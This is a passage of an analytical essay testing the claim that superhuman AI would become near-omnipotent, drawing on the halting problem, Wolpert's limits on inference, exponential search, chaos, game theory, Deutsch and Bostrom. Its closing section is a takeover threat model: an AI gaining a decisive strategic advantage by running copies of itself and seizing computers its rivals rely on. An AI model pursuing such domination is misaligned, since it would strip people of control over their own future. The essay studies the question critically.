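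The mathematics is right, but it gives only the minimum amount of evidence needed. The bits must also come from an observation for which the hypotheses predict different results. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the fall of an apple by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. An ideal reasoner could therefore think of relativity but would have little reason to prefer it to Newton's theory, which is simpler to apply and predicts the same images. Yudkowsky acknowledged that relativity would perhaps not be the leading hypothesis at that stage.

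The history of relativity supports both sides. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, but nobody explained the discrepancy until Einstein did in 1915. A better reasoner might have explained it from the same evidence decades earlier. But Einstein also predicted that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gives. Astronomers could test this only during a total eclipse, so they had to wait until 1919, and greater intelligence could not have made the eclipse happen sooner.

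Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* cites his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", from a 2024 essay in which he discussed the limits the physical world sets. In the same essay he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up that would be very large by historical standards but far from instant.

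Drug development shows how such a speed-up could happen even if experiments stay slow. Clinical trials of a new drug typically take six or seven years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. An AI that could pick the successful drugs in advance would get ten times as many new medicines from the same number of trials. Yudkowsky's argument applies to this kind of gain, because better use of existing evidence means fewer wasted tests. But each medicine would still take years to reach patients. To learn whether a treatment keeps people alive for five years, doctors have to wait five years or find and test an earlier sign that predicts survival.

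The delay matters most when each discovery depends on the previous one. Researchers can run a thousand separate trials at once, but ten five-year trials take 50 years if each depends on the result of the one before. The length of the experiment then sets a minimum generation time, so by Ord's theorem such knowledge cannot grow to infinity in a finite time, however fast the thinking between experiments becomes.

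## Whether knowledge and computing power could amount to omnipotence

The fifth premise is that knowledge gives its holder a matching degree of power over the world. A generous test is to imagine a reasoner with as much computing power as physics allows and ask what it still could not know or do.

### The halting problem and Wolpert's theorem

No computer can solve certain problems, however fast it is. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A second program, D, could then take the text of any program and use H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's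 prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

An omniscient computer would know which programs eventually stop, so Turing's proof rules one out, even with unlimited memory and time. But the proof only rules out a single method that works for every program. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it found one. Watching the program run could never show that it would run forever, but the proof that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026 settles the question.

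Real computers have finite memory, so a big enough machine could in principle decide whether a program running on one will ever stop. A program whose whole state fits into n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. For 400 bits, that is 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ steps, more than Lloyd's estimate of all the operations performed in the observable universe since the Big Bang.

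In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert found a similar limit on prediction, observation and memory. He started from the set of all possible histories of the universe and described any predicting device by how someone sets it up, including the question they ask, and by whether it answers yes or no. The device can "infer" a fact if, for each value the fact could have, some setup guarantees that it will correctly answer whether the fact has that value. Wolpert proved that for every device there is some fact it cannot infer.

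A later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), gives a very short proof that no device can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. If the device is asked whether its answer will be no, both yes and no are wrong. The same question can be put in terms of the outside world. The states of the universe at 11 a.m. in which the device is answering yes lead, by the laws of physics, to a certain set of states at noon. The device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

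The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Wolpert shows that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. The proof holds even in a finite clockwork universe, and even if someone gives the intellect the right answer in advance. It does not depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light.

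Some possible device can infer any single fact, but no device can infer them all. This rules out literal omniscience for anything that is part of the universe, though not for a god outside it. Wolpert accepts that the limit is often irrelevant in practice.

### Problems that need exponential search

Many problems that a computer could solve in principle would take far too long. If the only way to solve a problem with n yes-or-no choices is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, doubling the computing power raises the largest solvable n by only one. The table assumes that each computer runs for a year and tests one combination per operation.

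| Computer | Operations in a year | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips at the end of 2026 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
| All matter in the observable universe | 10¹¹⁰ | 365 |

A better algorithm can often avoid this kind of search. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has almost 99,000 digits, so nobody could try them all. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long, and by June researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. A delivery company would have lost almost nothing by using the route fourteen months before the proof,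 so a system that can't always find perfect answers can still have a great deal of practical power.

Computer scientists group such problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly, as with a completed sudoku. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. Some problems turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which three researchers in Kanpur, India, showed to be in P in 2002. If every problem in NP were in P, most encryption would fail.

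In 2026 AI models found a surprising shortcut for 3-SAT, one of the best-known hard problems. The task is to set n switches so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. For about 25 years many researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the worst cases take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker speed bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

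Suppose such a shortcut needed 2^√n steps for n switches. (The real algorithms have different running times.) A computer that could manage 2¹⁰⁰ steps would handle 10,000 switches instead of 100, and doubling its power would add 201 switches instead of one. But the number of steps would still grow with n, so large enough problems would remain out of reach. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he expected no immediate consequences for most people.

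In other cases mathematicians have proved that no shortcut exists. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that solving chess on an n × n board takes exponential time in general. A quantum computer can search 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2^(n/2) steps, so doubling its power raises the n it can handle by two. But it cannot do better than that if testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others.

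AI is now finding limits on computation as well as shortcuts. In November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers and a proof that no method can make the work grow more slowly as the tables get larger. Doubling the tables' width and height multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with eight for the method taught in school. OpenAI and Anthropic also proved that certain algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently with arithmetic operations. A more intelligent reasoner could find every shortcut that exists, but it could not create one that mathematics rules out.

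### Chaos and the weather

Prediction can also fail because a reasoner's measurements are slightly wrong. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in measuring the starting state is ε, and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is

error(t) = εe^(λt).

Suppose that a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ. Setting εe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

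T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Halving the initial error ε extends the forecast horizon by (ln 2)/λ, the time errors take to double. Each further halving adds the same amount, so exponential progress in precision extends the forecast only linearly.

Weather forecasts for the middle latitudes are useful for about ten days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend this to about 15. If each further tenfold cut also added five days, measurements a million times as precise as today's would add only 30 days in total. Forecasting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would take measurements about 10⁷¹ times as precise.

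More computing alone would help even less. Weather models divide the air into boxes, and halving each box's width, depth and height, along with the time step, takes 16 times the computing. If this halved the error, the 93 doublings between the world's AI chips and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would allow 23 halvings, which would extend forecasts by about 35 days. The calculation also assumes that observations improve as quickly.

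The actual limit could be stricter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so measuring finer detail would bring smaller and smaller gains. If the first halving of measurement error added 1.5 days to the forecast and each later one added 20% less than the one before, all the halvings would add only 7.5 days (1.5/0.2). On this view, no amount of precision could extend useful forecasts much beyond two weeks.

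Vonich and Hakim challenge that figure with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They took forecasts for every day of 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error after ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after 33 days. But the method uses the later weather to find the starting conditions, so it cannot yet produce a real forecast. Some of the adjustments also seem to correct faults in GraphCast, because they reduced the error in a different model by only 21%. The result is good evidence that two weeks is not a hard limit for large weather patterns. It does not change how the horizon depends on the initial error, since errors still doubled about every 5.8 days over most of the first two weeks.

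A reasoner might not need to predict a chaotic system if it could control the system. Freeman Dyson recalled that John von Neumann, around 1950, hoped to predict the stable parts of the weather and steer the unstable parts with small, well-placed pushes. The idea has some merit, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small interventions. But choosing the right push requires predicting its effect, so the reasoner could steer only as far ahead as it could forecast. It would have to keep measuring and correcting, with equipment spread across much of the world.

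### Losing positions and unpredictable opponents

Ord denies that an optimal reasoner would be omnipotent, partly because even perfect knowledge does not guarantee success in unbalanced games. In Nim, for example, two players take turns removing any number of coins from one of two piles, and whoever takes the last coin wins. If the piles start equal, the second player can win by copying each of the first player's moves in the other pile. An all-knowing player who had to move first would then lose to a child who knew this strategy.

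In chess, a large material disadvantage has a similar effect. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) estimates that DeepMind's AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 Elo points without its queen, compared with 3,500 at full strength. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then be about 316 times as likely to beat it as to lose, if we ignore draws. The estimate for AlphaZero without its queen is probably too low. Since 2024, a version of the chess program Leela trained to play without its queen has beaten titled players in fast games. It can win from a theoretically lost position because people, unlike the child with the copying trick, do not know the winning reply to every move. So how much a superior mind can achieve from a bad position depends on how hard the position is for its opponent.

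Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will win a third of the rounds, on average, against any opponent who cannot see or control the die. People who choose without a die fall into patterns that a good predictor can exploit. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) presents a theorem that no AI can outperform people in every game if people know its strategy, respond to it rationally, and make choices that it can neither control nor exactly predict. These conditions are hard to meet, and the theorem would not apply if people did not know the strategy of a much more intelligent opponent or responded badly to it.

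Two equally powerful reasoners would limit each other. Wolpert proved that if two devices can be set up independently, they cannot both be certain to predict each other correctly. In one simple case, two equally accurate devices can each be right at most three times out of four. They also cannot both control each other, if control means forcing an outcome and knowing what that outcome is. Wolpert jokingly called a group of these results a "monotheism theorem", because a universe can contain at most one such all-predicting device.

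### From a design to the finished machine

A reasoner that knew exactly what to do would still have to act within the laws of physics. It could not exceed the physical limits on energy and computation, or affect a planet ten light-years away in less than ten years. Much of the past would also be impossible to recover. If a library burned down long ago and no copies of its books survived, the heat and light that carried traces of them would now be spread across space, and much of it could never be caught.

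Building also takes time. Humanity would have to double its present energy use about 44 times to use all of the Sun's output, and a complete design for the solar collectors would not supply that energy. If machines could build more machines fast enough to double the supply every year, the job would take 44 years, or 440 if each doubling took ten years. Better designs could shorten the doubling time, but mining, moving and assembling the material would still take time.

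### Deutsch's principle and technological maturity

The British physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case that knowledge brings power on this scale. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If a task remained impossible whatever anyone knew, he says, that would be a testable regularity in nature, and such a regularity would itself be a law forbidding the task.

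Deutsch's principle is a serious argument against people who call something impossible just because nobody knows how to do it. Flight and nuclear power seemed impossible until people learned the relevant facts. But the principle defines the possible by the laws of physics, so it supports only the moderate reading of omnipotence. It also applies to each task separately. A civilisation might know how to use a star's fuel for either computing or travel, yet not have enough fuel to do both. Wolpert's theorems are similar in that some device can infer each fact, but no device can infer them all.

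The principle also does not imply that anyone will find the knowledge, or when. Deutsch thinks that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting the content of a discovery would mean already having made it. He also expects there always to be infinitely more to learn. His views therefore do not support predictions of near-omniscience by a particular date.

Nick Bostrom's idea of technological maturity comes closer to the moderate reading. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he uses the term for a level of productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". He has also conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. The conjecture is plausible if progress never gets permanently stuck, but "eventually" could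 mean a century or a million years. It doesn't require exponential growth, because slow, steady progress would also reach a finite maximum.

Technological maturity describes what a civilisation's technology can do, which may be far more than any one member can do. Two rivals with perfect technology could spend all their resources blocking each other, leaving each with little power over the other despite having enormous power over nature.

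### Decisive advantage

A defender could reply that an AI system or its owners would not need omnipotence, only a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and none of the limits from logic, search or chaos rules one out. People cannot solve the halting problem or forecast next month's weather, but the future of gorillas still depends mostly on people. Among humans, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with a force of 168 men.

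This claim is much stronger than the argument for omnipotence, but it needs different evidence. It depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals, which curves of total computing or the best model's abilities do not measure. If two developers follow the same exponential and one is ahead by a time L, the leader's ability is always

2^(L/T)

times the other's, where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of a year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable, and that ratio never changes however long both keep growing. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. This is why Ord thinks that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, as it could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in ability.

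The leader's advantage over a rival may not last. If ability follows an S-curve, the leader slows down first and the rival catches up as both approach the ceiling. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, either to stop the rival or to gain something the rival could not match later. It would also have to turn better plans into factories, weapons, money or political support, and computing power can only partly shorten the time this takes.

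Weaker rivals can resist the leader in the meantime. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can threaten enormous damage even if the leader is better at almost everything, so the leader would need to find the submarines, disable them or persuade their commanders not to fire. Several weaker rivals could also combine. Pizarro relied on thousands of local allies to conquer the Incas, after a civil war and probably an epidemic had already weakened them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at first and did not use its monopoly to dominate the world.

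An AI system might overcome these obstacles more easily than a country would, because it could run many copies of itself, coordinate them closely and perhaps gain control of computers that its opponents rely on. Whether that would be enough depends on how well the opponents protect those computers, how soon they notice and what the system can do without their help. A decisive advantage could therefore come well before computing reaches any physical limit, or never come if several developers remain close in capability.
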